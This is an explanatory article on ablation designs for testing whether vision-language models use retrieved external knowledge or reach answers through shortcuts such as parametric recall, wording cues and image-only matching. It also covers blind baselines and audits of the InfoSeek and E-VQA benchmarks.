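# Testing whether vision-language models use external knowledge: ablation designs and shortcut answers

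## What it means for a model to use external knowledge

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Training on very large collections of images and text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The facts it can recall from those weights are its parametric knowledge. This knowledge may be incomplete or out of date, and correcting it usually requires costly retraining, so developers often connect the model to an external source. *Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Davis, Sadiq and colleagues, 2025) defines an augmented model as one that draws on outside information or computation while it produces an answer, rather than during training. The external source may be a collection of documents, a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as links between things), a symbolic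 module that runs a program or applies rules of logic, or a tool such as a calculator.

Models usually get external knowledge for factual questions through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as pairing a language model whose weights stay fixed with a body of text that can change. A retriever searches the text for relevant passages, and the model generates its answer from the question and those passages. Experimenters can use ablation tests to check whether the passages affect the answer. In these tests, they remove or change one part of the system and observe the effect on the output.

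### From a photograph to an answer

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about images. In knowledge-based VQA, the answer should require facts that the image does not show. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a church with the question "Which year was this building constructed?" The answer, 1955, cannot be found in the photograph.

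A typical system goes about it in four steps.

1. It identifies the building by comparing the photograph with the images or descriptions in a knowledge base, and arrives at Dominus Flevit Church.
2. It retrieves the Wikipedia article on that church.
3. It reads the article for the part that bears on construction.
4. It answers: 1955.

Real systems divide the process a little differently. *UniHEAR* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline as one that first retrieves a shortlist of candidate entities, then reranks the shortlist with a finer comparison, and finally generates an answer from the text on the best candidate. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) defines the goal more formally as selecting, from a knowledge base of possibly millions of pages, the section that gives enough evidence for the correct answer. Each page has a representative image and several sections of text.

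Any of these steps can fail on its own. The retriever may return an article about a different church, or the right article but the wrong section. The model may also have the right section in its input and still produce the wrong year. Testing is difficult because the model can still correctly answer "1955" after a step has failed, and the answer alone doesn't reveal how the model reached it.

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) contains 14,055 questions about everyday photographs, such as which American president has a connection with the stuffed animal in the picture (a teddy bear, hence Theodore Roosevelt). It has no fixed knowledge base, so a system may look for the missing fact anywhere. InfoSeek (Chen and colleagues) covers finer details of particular things, such as buildings, animals and aircraft. It combines 8,900 questions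 written by people with more than 1.3 million generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. *Encyclopedic VQA* (E-VQA; Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) has 221,000 question-answer pairs about species and landmarks, each with up to five images. It comes with two million Wikipedia articles and marks the section that supports each answer, so a tester can check whether a system that answered correctly had the right evidence.

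### The inference and its rivals

The inference under test is short. Accuracy rises when an external source is added; therefore the model uses the source. The premise concerns a score and the conclusion concerns how the model arrived at its answers, and a good deal can happen in between. A shortcut answer is a correct answer that the model reached by some route other than the one the test aims to measure. At least six explanations compete with use of the source:

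- Parametric recall. The model may have met the date of Dominus Flevit in training and produce 1955 from its weights, with the article sitting unread in its input.
- A guess from the wording. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) has the example of a model that answers "blue" to a question about the colour of the sky, giving little weight to the picture.
- Matching on the image alone. A photograph of Michigan Central Station, in the example of Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, leads the retriever to the station's own article whatever the question asks.
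- A regularising effect in training, meaning that the addition merely keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, got similar improvements from pointing a model at random parts of the image as from pointing it at the relevant parts.
- Extra tokens or capacity. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and a longer input or an added module with weights of its own may change the output for reasons unrelated to any fact. Cuconasu and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that random documents could raise accuracy, an effect that Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, found to depend heavily on the prompt and on the limit on answer length.
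- Answer clues in the way someone selected the source. If a tester picks a paragraph because it contains "1955", and it contains no other year, the model can answer any "which year" question by copying the only candidate.

A model that can already recall the date should answer correctly with or without the article, as long as the two runs differ only in the source. Often they differ in other ways too, which is how recall and guessing can produce a rise in accuracy. The augmented system may contain a larger language model, or its developers may have trained it further on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues concluded that such training can draw out knowledge a model had already stored, so a comparison that ignores this would attribute the training's effect to the retriever.

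A model can also use a source less visibly, without taking the answer from it. Suppose the model fails to recognise the church but has the date in its weights under the church's name. The title of the retrieved article supplies the name, and the model then recalls 1955 without reading any further. It has used the source to identify the building and its own weights for the date, so it would be misleading to call this either plain use of the source or no use.

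Matching on the image is a shortcut only if a paper claims that its retriever combines the image with the question. Lee and colleagues regard the older benchmarks, where the photograph shows the article's subject, as a well-posed task. Finding the station's article from the photograph is a legitimate way to do that task, but it isn't evidence that the retriever also uses the question. A paper that claims it does needs another test.

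### Use as a counterfactual

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with citations in text-only systems. A model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document with the answer may reply "Berlin" and cite the document. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from its weights and then found a matching passage. They therefore define a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

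By the same reasoning, a model uses an external source on a question if its answer depends on the source's content in the way the task intends. A model that uses the article would answer 1938 if the article gave that as the year of construction, and would keep its original answer if the article differed only in a detail about the altar.

The usual formula for retrieval shows why this dependence needs a test of its own. Hu, Iscen and colleagues (2022), in *REVEAL*, an early system that trained the retriever and the answer generator together, write the probability of an answer as

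p(y | x) = Σ p(M | x) · p(y | x, M)

where x is the image with its question, y is the answer, M is a set of retrieved entries, and the sum runs over the possible sets. The factor p(M | x) describes retrieval and p(y | x, M) describes generation. Nothing in the formula forces p(y | x, M) to vary with M. If the generator ignores the entries, that factor is the same for every M, the retrieval probabilities sum to one, and the system answers from x alone. It still has a retriever, and it may still score well.

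The definition mentions the task because dependence on content is not quite enough. In the earlier example of a paragraph with a single year in it, a model that copies the year will change its answer whenever the year changes, whether from 1955 to 1938 or to 1712, so its answer depends on the source. But if the paragraph also mentions a restoration in 1980, the same model may go wrong, because it never connected the year with the construction of the building.

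Removing a source and changing it can also lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses it. A model that can recall 1955 will answer correctly without the article, which suggests that it does not need the source. If the article contains 1938 instead, the model may answer 1938, which shows that it follows the source when one is present. These results are compatible because a model can follow an article even when it could answer without it.

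### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers often run together the claim that a source helps, the claim that its content helps, and the claim that the model reasons over the content as intended. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model answers 40% of questions correctly alone, 46% with an irrelevant article of the same length, and 55% with the retrieved article. The source helps by 15 percentage points. Its content accounts for 9 of them, and the other 6 come with any article at all. In general,

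real − off = (real − placebo) + (placebo − off)

where each word stands for the accuracy in that run. The difference between the real source and the placebo is the content effect.

The second bracket can be negative. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports cases in which merely adding text seems to harm the performance of text-only models. If the irrelevant article in the invented example had lowered accuracy to 35%, the content effect would be 20 points, larger than the observed rise of 15. A flat score is therefore poor evidence that a model does not use its source, because harm from the added text can cancel out a gain from its content.

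The evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two products may only need to know that the source helps. A developer who promises that editing the database will update the answers needs evidence that the answers follow the content. A claim that the model reasons about the source needs the most evidence, because even if changing the content often changes the answers, the model may just be copying the only year on the page.

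### The four conditions

Four test conditions recur in this work, under various names. Each changes what the model receives along with the photograph and the question.

| Condition | What the model receives in the church example | What the condition can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No article | Recall and guessing that need no source |
| Gold | The section that contains the construction date | Retrieval failure as the reason for a low score; image matching by the retriever |
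| Placebo | A section of the same form and size that cannot help with the question | Extra tokens or capacity; a regularising effect, if the placebo is also present in training |
| Altered | The right section, with 1955 changed to 1938 | Recall, including recall prompted by the church's name; a guess from the wording |

The off condition excludes recall and guessing only if the model, the prompt and the training stay the same. This is difficult for a system that always had a source during training, because switching the source off at test time gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, which may cause part of any drop in performance. A second model trained without the source allows a fairer comparison, but it introduces differences between the two training runs.

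Many papers call the gold condition "oracle". It removes the retriever from the test, so a low score suggests that the model has trouble reading the evidence or reasoning from it. It is also the condition most vulnerable to answer clues, because someone chose the section for containing the answer. A high gold score shows how well the model can do when given the right text, but not whether it read the text or picked out the only phrase that fits the expected answer type.

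The choice of filler matters a great deal for the placebo. Mazuryk and colleagues distinguish random documents, drawn from the whole collection, from distracting ones, which resemble the question closely enough to rank high in a search but lack the answer. A random passage about a river matches the real article in little except length. A distracting passage about another church is a closer match, but it may contain its own construction date and lead the model to a wrong answer, which would inflate the content effect. *CUE-R* (2026) removes, replaces or duplicates single pieces of evidence. Duplication would be a useful addition because it lengthens the input without introducing a new fact.

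The altered condition gives the most direct evidence of dependence, since a model is unlikely to produce 1938 from memory or from the wording of the question. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a model that relied on the original document may respond to an altered one by using other evidence or its own memory, so a model that still answers 1955 might have used the correct article. The condition also does not rule out answer clues, because a model that copies the only year in the passage would always pass. To detect such copying, the tester has to leave several plausible years in the passage and change only the construction year.

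## Finding the questions a model can answer without the source

An external source cannot raise accuracy on questions that the model already answers correctly. If a benchmark consists largely of such questions, even a good retriever will look useless on it. It is therefore useful to find these questions before running any ablation. Testers usually do this by giving the model less than the full input and checking which questions it still answers correctly. They can supply the question alone, the question with a caption in place of the image, the question and image without the source, or inputs shuffled between examples.

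In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran all of these except the shuffling on 21 models, using 30,000 open-ended questions tied to a fixed copy of Wikipedia. They then added the names of the people or things in the image and, in a further run, the gold evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Question only | Description instead of image | Question and image | Names added | Gold evidence added |
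|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 10.1 | 27.3 | 68.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 72.2 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2 | 14.7 | 57.1 | 79.7 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 8.9 | 15.0 | 54.2 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.1 | 8.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 | 77.5 |

Without a source, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 2.2% of the questions from their wording alone and 57.1% when it also had the image. A tester who ran only the question-only test would have concluded that nearly every question needed retrieval.

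### The question alone

In the church example, the model would receive "Which year was this building constructed?" and no photograph. A high text-only score means that the wording, the answer options or general knowledge is enough to answer many of the questions, but it doesn't show which of these the model used. *Understanding the Role of LLMs in Multimodal Evaluation Benchmarks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question that asks for the capital of Mississippi and comes with a map that isn't needed to answer it. In other cases, only one of the options fits the wording. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy, over eight answers per question, of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions.

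Answer options account for a good part of the scores models get without the image. On the 960 multiple-choice questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it. In an extreme case from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B reached 100% without images on a five-option task whose answer layout never changed. When Jiang and colleagues removed the options from MMMU, the accuracy of InternVL2-Llama3-76B with the image fell from 72.5% to 17.1%, but the share of its accuracy that depended on having the image rose from 15.1% to 59.5%. Open-ended questions are therefore the better choice when the tester can choose the format.

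The best-known study of answers without images is by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*. They tested four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the 2.5 and 3 versions of Gemini Pro) on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). Each model answered once with the images or video frames and once without them, under the same prompt, which still referred to the visual input. In this situation models often describe an image that does not exist and reason from it, which is the "mirage" of the title. The measure is

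mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models retained 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

These percentages would be lower if they were corrected for guessing. VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. MMMU-Pro has four options per question in this study. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of its 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, against 76.0% with them, for a mirage score of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both figures lowers the ratio to 45%, which is still high for a model that hasn't seen the images.

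The prompt also affects how many questions a model answers correctly without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, including in most subjects of MMMU-Pro. A tester who wants to find every question the model can answer blind should omit the image without changing the prompt.

Training on the benchmark can expose further shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On the held-out test, it outscored the frontier models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. If developers have trained the augmented system on a benchmark's training set, the question-only model needs the same training for a fair comparison.

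A benchmark can still have shortcuts when its question-only score is low. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* describes shortcuts that combine a word in the question with an object in the picture, which a question-only run can't detect because it leaves out the image. A low question-only score also doesn't show how much of the image a model needs. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models dropped to near chance without the image on three benchmarks. One of these was POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture. But two of the models lost only about 3% on POPE when three quarters of the image tokens were deleted, so they used the image but needed little of its detail.

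### A caption in place of the image

Replacing the image with a caption gives the model only a rough description of the picture. A high score suggests that this description, together with facts in the model's weights, is enough to answer the questions. But a caption may itself contain the answer, so the tester should search the captions for it.

In *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models*, Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2021) generated one caption per image and gave it, with the question, to BERT, an early text-only language model. This system scored 32.5% on OK-VQA, while a multimodal model of comparable size that started from the same BERT weights and received image features scored 29.6%. BERT with the question alone scored 21.2%. In one example, the question asked where the animal in the picture lives in the wild. The caption identified the animal as an elephant, and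 BERT answered "Africa" using knowledge stored in its weights.

The text-only caption model led partly because OK-VQA has little training data. Salaberria and colleagues suspected that its roughly 9,000 training examples were too few for the multimodal model to learn to read image features. After both models had trained on VQA 2.0, a much larger dataset about the visible contents of images, they effectively tied on OK-VQA, at 36.0% and 35.7%. On VQA 2.0, the caption model scored 59.6% and the multimodal model 65.8%. Even so, OK-VQA scores are hard to use as evidence that an external source helps. On an earlier version of the dataset, the caption model scored 36.3% with no source, while ConceptBERT, a multimodal system with a knowledge graph, scored 33.7%.

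A low caption score is harder to interpret, because the caption may have left out what the model needed. No model that Ma and colleagues tested scored above 15.0% with a description. Many of their questions are about particular people and things, and a model that knows when Dominus Flevit was built still could not identify it from a caption such as "a stone church on a hillside".

### The question and the image, with no source

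The off condition, which papers often call "closed-book", runs the model without the source. Here it is used to sort questions rather than to measure the source's effect. A correct answer shows that the model did not need the source on that occasion, but not whether it recalled the fact, inferred it from something visible or guessed.

Closed-book runs can also contradict a benchmark's own description. A third of the questions from Ma and colleagues ask how someone or something looks in a different photograph, which they define as requiring an image from the knowledge base. Without that image, the 21 models still answered between 42.8% and 58.0% of these questions correctly, so the definition does not establish that a question needs the source. The models may have remembered the scene, or the right answer may have been likely given the photograph they had.

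When a model fails, the tester will want to know whether it failed to recognise the subject or lacked the fact. Jiang and colleagues separated the two by removing the image and writing the subject's name into the question. For example, "What is the date this aircraft took the first flight?" became a question about the Airbus A310. They tested eight open models with 4.2 to 76 billion parameters. The models scored between 65.8% and 94.7% on ViQuAE, a set of questions about named people, places and things, and between 43.9% and 61.6% on InfoSeek. With neither image nor name, they had averaged about 25% on ViQuAE and about 7% on InfoSeek.

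So the language part of these models already held around half of the InfoSeek facts. For those questions, an article's title could be enough, as in the church example. The effect can be large. In the table above, adding names raised GPT-4o's score from 27.3% to 68.8%.

The text version measures a model's knowledge only approximately. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model identified the Beatles in a photograph and correctly named the stadium where they played their last concert, but answered incorrectly when the question named the band and included no photograph. Testers can overlook fewer known facts by wording each question in several ways and counting a fact as known if the model reliably produces it in response to any of them.

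### Inputs shuffled between examples

Removing an image creates a kind of input that may never have appeared in the model's training data, and some models cannot run without an image. For those models, *HumanVQA* used a plain grey picture. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, instead replaced the image with one from another, randomly chosen example. The image and the question are then both normal, but they no longer match.

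Write A(v, q) for accuracy with the correct image v and question q, and put a prime on anything taken from another example. The drop due to the image is

A(v, q) − A(v′, q)

and the drop due to the question is A(v, q) − A(v, q′). Shuffling both gives A(v′, q′), the accuracy to expect when neither input is informative. The difference A(v′, q) − A(v′, q′) then measures how far the question alone takes the model above that baseline.

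Madaan and colleagues applied this to 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, taking the majority answer of three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. With the correct question and a random image, accuracy was 34.9 points above the shuffled baseline on AI2D, 26 points above it on GQA (a set of questions about everyday scenes) and about 11 on MMMU. On MMBench, a broad test of visual abilities, the correct image with a random question scored 41 points above the baseline, because a model can often pick the option that matches the picture without knowing the question. MME, POPE, COCO and V* were the only benchmarks that required both the image and the question. Even in COCO, models could often answer the questions about relative location from the text alone, though the overall average didn't show this.

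A high score after shuffling shows that the replaced input was unnecessary for many questions. A large drop is harder to interpret, because a random image removes the right information and adds wrong information, which may mislead a model that would have guessed correctly from the text. Comparing scores on the shuffled and image-free versions gives some idea of how much the wrong information matters. The study used only multiple-choice questions, so its figures probably overstate how well a model can do with one input when it has to produce the answer itself.

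### Building a subset that needs the source

With these results the tester can select the questions on which a source has something to contribute. A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model without the source several times on every question, with and without the image. Use the prompt from the main experiment, and shuffle any answer options between runs.
2. Set aside the questions that the model answers correctly more often than guessing would explain.
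3. Check that the remaining questions have an answer in the gold evidence.
4. Run the model without the source again on the remaining questions, and use this new score as the baseline.
5. Report results on the full benchmark next to those on the subset.

Testers should ask each question more than once, because one correct answer may be luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three. Removing every question the model gets right even once would discard many that it answered by luck, while removing only those it gets right every time would keep some that it can partly answer without the source. Neither cut-off is obviously right, and the tester should choose one in advance.

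The third step is included because a model can fail for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as a wrong label. *MEMORA* (2026), a benchmark of memory for events in video, treats failure without the source as "a proxy for weak closed-book support", not as proof that a question depends on the source. Accuracy with gold evidence gives a useful upper limit. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) measures the room for improvement as accuracy with gold evidence minus accuracy without any. On existing text-only benchmarks, three frontier models scored 31 to 78% without evidence, leaving 18 to 54 points that retrieval could add. On questions rewritten to prevent recall, the room for improvement grew to between 42 and 76 points.

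The tester also has to decide which models must fail a question without the source for it to be kept. For an ablation on one model, only that model's failures matter. For a comparison between models, Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the models answered correctly without images. With three models, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. This filter is severe because it also removes every question that any of the three models guessed correctly by luck.

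### Regression to the mean

Choosing questions because a model got them wrong makes its later scores look like progress. In an invented example, a model faces 1,000 questions with four options each. It knows 200 answers and guesses at random on the other 800, so in a single run without the source it gets 400 right, 200 of them by luck. The tester keeps the 600 it missed and adds a useless source. The model guesses again on those 600 and gets about 150 right.

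Accuracy on the subset has risen from 0% to 25% for reasons unrelated to the source. It started at 0% only because the tester picked the questions on which the guesses failed. This is regression to the mean, in which a result selected for being unusually bad tends to be followed by one closer to the average. The same problem occurs with open-ended questions when a model answers them correctly on some attempts but not others.

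A fresh run without the source would also score about 25% in this example, and the apparent gain would disappear. This only works if the model can give different answers on the fresh run. At temperature 0, the model always picks its most likely next token, so an identical prompt will mostly reproduce the same wrong answers. The baseline then stays near zero, while the longer prompt with the source produces new guesses. Shuffling the options, rewording the question or sampling at a higher temperature avoids this problem.

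*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of whether further training improves language models, used the same remedy. It selected problems based on 8 attempts at each, then measured the baseline separately with 128 attempts. *RECON* (2026), a text-only benchmark, had three models attempt 1,604 questions without the source and removed 190 that they could answer. It reports their closed-book score on the remaining questions and correctly describes it as a "downward-biased floor".

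Selection also distorts comparisons between models that were used to select the questions and models that were not. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied benchmarks that keep the questions few models in a panel can solve. If the same answers are used for selection and scoring, being on the panel can never raise a model's score. On a coding benchmark, being one of eight panel members lowered a model's score by about 4 points, and being one of 96 lowered it by 0.39. Scoring the members of an eight-model panel on answers to a differently worded prompt reduced the penalty to 1.24 points. Some penalty presumably remained because models tend to fail on the same questions again. For a comparison between models, it is safer to select the questions with a large panel of models that are not being compared.

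### When models learn more

Newer models may be able to answer questions without the source that current models cannot. MMMU-Pro filtered out the MMMU questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 later answered nearly half of its questions without images. *MultiHaystack* (2026), a benchmark of retrieval from images, videos and documents, applied a similar filter and found that GPT-5 scored 4.28% with nothing retrieved. The paper concludes that reporting a run without retrieval is not meaningful for this benchmark. That is reasonable for the models it tested, but anyone testing a newer model should repeat the run.

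A source helps less when there are fewer questions the model can't answer without it. Ma and colleagues found that a system that planned several searches raised GPT-4o's score from 27.3% to 49.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 57.1% to 61.9%, with the same planner and search tools. Gemini had fewer unanswered questions to gain on, so its smaller gain is not evidence that it uses retrieved information less well. Stored knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference in gains between models, however. Step3-VL-10B and GPT-5.4 started with similar scores, 38.8% and 37.5%, but Step3-VL-10B gained 6.4 points while GPT-5.4 gained 14.7.

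Questions about events after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, can temporarily avoid this problem. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) provides 107,143 questions about images from news, videos and academic papers published between April 2024 and May 2025. Models with later cutoffs may have seen that material. More recent question sets exist for text. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) has 200 questions about facts specific to news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, though earlier reports may have foreshadowed some of the events. *FutureBench* (2026) covers events up to April 2026, with 1,802 questions about events after the tested models' cutoffs and 1,827 about earlier ones.

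*FutureBench* uses dates, but it also tests each model on every question without context and uses the results to decide what to count as already known to that model. Vision-language tests need this check even more, because a model can already have learned when the Dominus Flevit church was built, even if the photograph in the question was taken last month.

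## Checking that the benchmark requires the lookup

A question that a model can't answer without a source may still be useless for testing whether it uses one. Before accuracy can count as evidence of knowledge use, the benchmark has to meet three conditions:

1. A reader can derive the answer from the supplied source.
2. The question has only one correct answer.
3. The image alone does not pick out the document.

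The church question would be a bad test item if the article left out the year of construction, or if it gave 1953 as the start of work and 1955 as the end, since "constructed" could refer to either year. If the photograph alone is enough to find the article, a correct result doesn't show that the retriever used the question.

*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, July 2026) checked InfoSeek and E-VQA against these three conditions and found problems with all three.

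### Answers that the source does not support

InfoSeek is prone to unsupported answers because Chen and colleagues took most of its answers from Wikidata, while systems look for them in Wikipedia, and volunteers write the two independently. One question in the audit asks for the height above sea level of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The expected answer is 10 feet, but the article supplied with the benchmark doesn't give the elevation.

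The auditors first had one language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the article on each question's subject and judge whether it supported the expected answer. The model found no support for about 22% of InfoSeek answers and 1% of E-VQA answers. The low E-VQA figure makes sense because Mensink and colleagues had annotators work from the article and discarded template questions that couldn't be answered from it.

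The InfoSeek figure is more surprising because Chen and colleagues had already removed questions whose answers did not appear in the Wikipedia article, and in a manual check of 200 questions they found 97% of the answers there. The different criteria may explain part of the disagreement. A text search counts "Germany" as a match wherever the word occurs, even if the article never says that the building is in Germany. The auditors also used a collection of 100,000 articles that other researchers had released later, and its text may differ from what Chen and colleagues searched. Errors by the single model could also have raised the figure, but probably not by much. When the auditors later required two models to agree before removing a question as unsupported, they still removed 18.3% of InfoSeek.

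Some articles contradict the expected answer. InfoSeek's expected answer for the mass of a McLaren car is 1,302 kg, but the article gives 1,301 kg. InfoSeek's original scoring rule allows a 10% margin on numbers, so it would accept the article's figure, but a stricter rule might not.

Unsupported answers make a source look less useful than it is. If a retriever raises accuracy by 20 points on the supported questions and not at all on the other 22%, overall accuracy rises by only 15.6 points. Testers may want to keep the unsupported questions as a separate set. A correct answer to one of them can't have come from its article, so accuracy on the set gives a rough idea of how often the full system recalls or guesses.

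### Questions with more than one answer

Mensink and colleagues recorded a single answer per question on the grounds that it was "unambiguous given the knowledge base". The auditors disagreed for 59% of E-VQA questions, and also judged 47% of InfoSeek questions ambiguous. They looked for three kinds of missing detail:

- The attribute. "How big can this plant become?" could ask for height or diameter.
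- The time. "When is the mating period?" could call for a season, a month or the age at which an animal first mates.
- The place. "In which country or region does this animal live?" could have the answer "United States" or "North America".

Missing place details were the most common, at 27.5% of E-VQA and 30.3% of InfoSeek. (The three InfoSeek categories add up to 49.6%, slightly more than the stated total, perhaps because some questions belong to more than one.)

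Both percentages depend on how strictly one reads a question, and an ambiguous question can still have an answer that most people would give. But a system that reads the right section and answers "April to June" gets no credit if the benchmark's reference answer is "spring". A system trained on the benchmark may learn that the reference answer to such questions is usually a season, which improves its accuracy without improving how it reads the source.

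### The repair

The auditors repaired both benchmarks in four steps:

1. They had language models compare each expected answer with the article. For InfoSeek they used two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-v3.2, and removed a question as unsupported only if both found no support.
2. Where the article contradicted the expected answer, DeepSeek-v3.2 replaced it with the value in the article. They removed the question if the article supported no value.
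3. They added missing details to ambiguous questions with as few edits as possible.
4. They checked that the new question did not give away its answer, that the article still supported the answer, and that no other answer fitted.

This left 58,285 of 71,335 InfoSeek questions. For their experiments, the auditors used a subset of 1,924 that does not repeat a question about the same subject with different photographs. They had changed 76.1% of the questions and 38.8% of the answers in this subset. They kept all 4,750 E-VQA test questions, but reworded 48.5% of them and changed 2.9% of the answers.

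Two annotators then answered a sample of the repaired questions using only the correct evidence. They agreed with the expected answer on 92.9% of E-VQA and 91.5% of InfoSeek questions. Some of the remaining errors are hard to fix with small edits. For example, one question asks in which year the Nuremberg Palace of Justice officially opened. The expected answer is 1916, but the article only gives 1909 to 1916 as the construction period. The annotators did not answer the original questions, so their scores don't measure how much the repair helped. The check is still a good one to copy, and any tester can run it with little effort by giving people the correct evidence for about a hundred questions and examining every disagreement.

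### What the repair did to the rankings

The auditors ran five retrieval systems on the same questions before and after the repair, leaving the systems and images unchanged. Wiki-PRF searches several times with different tools and filters what it finds. ReflectiVA uses a model trained to mark relevant sections, and CoMeM compresses whole articles into numerical input for the model. EchoSight reorders the retrieved sections with a trained ranking model. IBA, the method introduced in *Ground Then Rank*, asks a model to choose the subject from a list of names before it looks for a section. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row shows Qwen2.5-VL without retrieval.

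| System | InfoSeek, original | InfoSeek, repaired | E-VQA, original | E-VQA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9 | 43.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| IBA | 34.5 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.7 |
| EchoSight | 30.9 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| CoMeM | 24.3 | 23.5 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.4 | 28.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

On InfoSeek, Wiki-PRF's lead over IBA fell from 10.4 points to 1.2, or about 23 questions, and ReflectiVA went from 2.8 points ahead of IBA to 4.3 points behind. On E-VQA, the methods kept the same order and no score moved by more than 1.2 points, even though the auditors had judged more of its questions ambiguous. The share of flawed questions is therefore a poor guide to how much repairing a benchmark will change its results.

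Three of the five auditors also developed IBA, which gained more from the repair than any other system. But EchoSight, which another group developed, also gained 6.3 points.

The auditors suggest that the new ranking favours systems that explicitly select a section over those that rely on a model to judge what is relevant. That explanation is hard to accept without another test, because Qwen2.5-VL (last row of the table) gained 6.9 points on InfoSeek with no evidence to select. Clearer questions evidently also help models answer from memory. Among 664 InfoSeek questions for which EchoSight had found a section about the right subject, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% where only the question changed and stayed at about 44% where only the answer changed.

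Rewording may also make guessing easier. In an E-VQA example, the auditors changed "When is the mating period?" to "Which season during the year is the mating period?" The new question has one correct answer, but there are only four seasons to choose from, and spring is an obvious guess. After any repair, the tester should repeat the runs without a source.

Those runs also change the estimate of how much retrieval helps. Wiki-PRF and CoMeM are both built on Qwen models. Wiki-PRF was 23.5 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL on the original InfoSeek questions and 15.3 points ahead on the repaired ones, while CoMeM went from 2.9 points ahead to 4.8 points behind. These are comparisons between whole systems, not clean ablations, but they show that flawed questions can change whether a source seems to help or harm.

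### A second object in the picture

All of these retrieval systems begin with a search that compares the photograph in the question with the images attached to the articles, without using the question's text. This search ranked the right article first for 43.5% of the repaired InfoSeek questions and in the top 20 for 75.8%. The figures for E-VQA were 13.4% and 48.9%.

The auditors placed a second image next to the photograph so that the photograph alone would be insufficient. In one version, the second object belongs to the same category, and the question identifies which one is meant. For example, a photograph of Elk Lake appears beside one of Lake Turgoyak, and the question is about the lake "on the right". In the other version, the second object belongs to a different category, such as a lizard beside the lake, and the question stays the same. Neither version changes the answer or the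 collection of articles.

A double-width picture may confuse an image search regardless of its content. The auditors therefore included two controls, one with a blank panel in place of the second object and one with the original photograph shown twice. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first search ranked the correct article at the top.

| Picture | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
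| Original photograph | 12.8 | 43.1 |
| Photograph and blank panel | 6.3 | 26.2 |
| Photograph shown twice | 9.9 | 36.9 |
| Second object, same category | 3.5 | 14.7 |
| Second object, different category | 2.9 | 20.4 |

The drop can be split in the same way as the effect of a source and its placebo:

original − two objects = (original − control) + (control − two objects)

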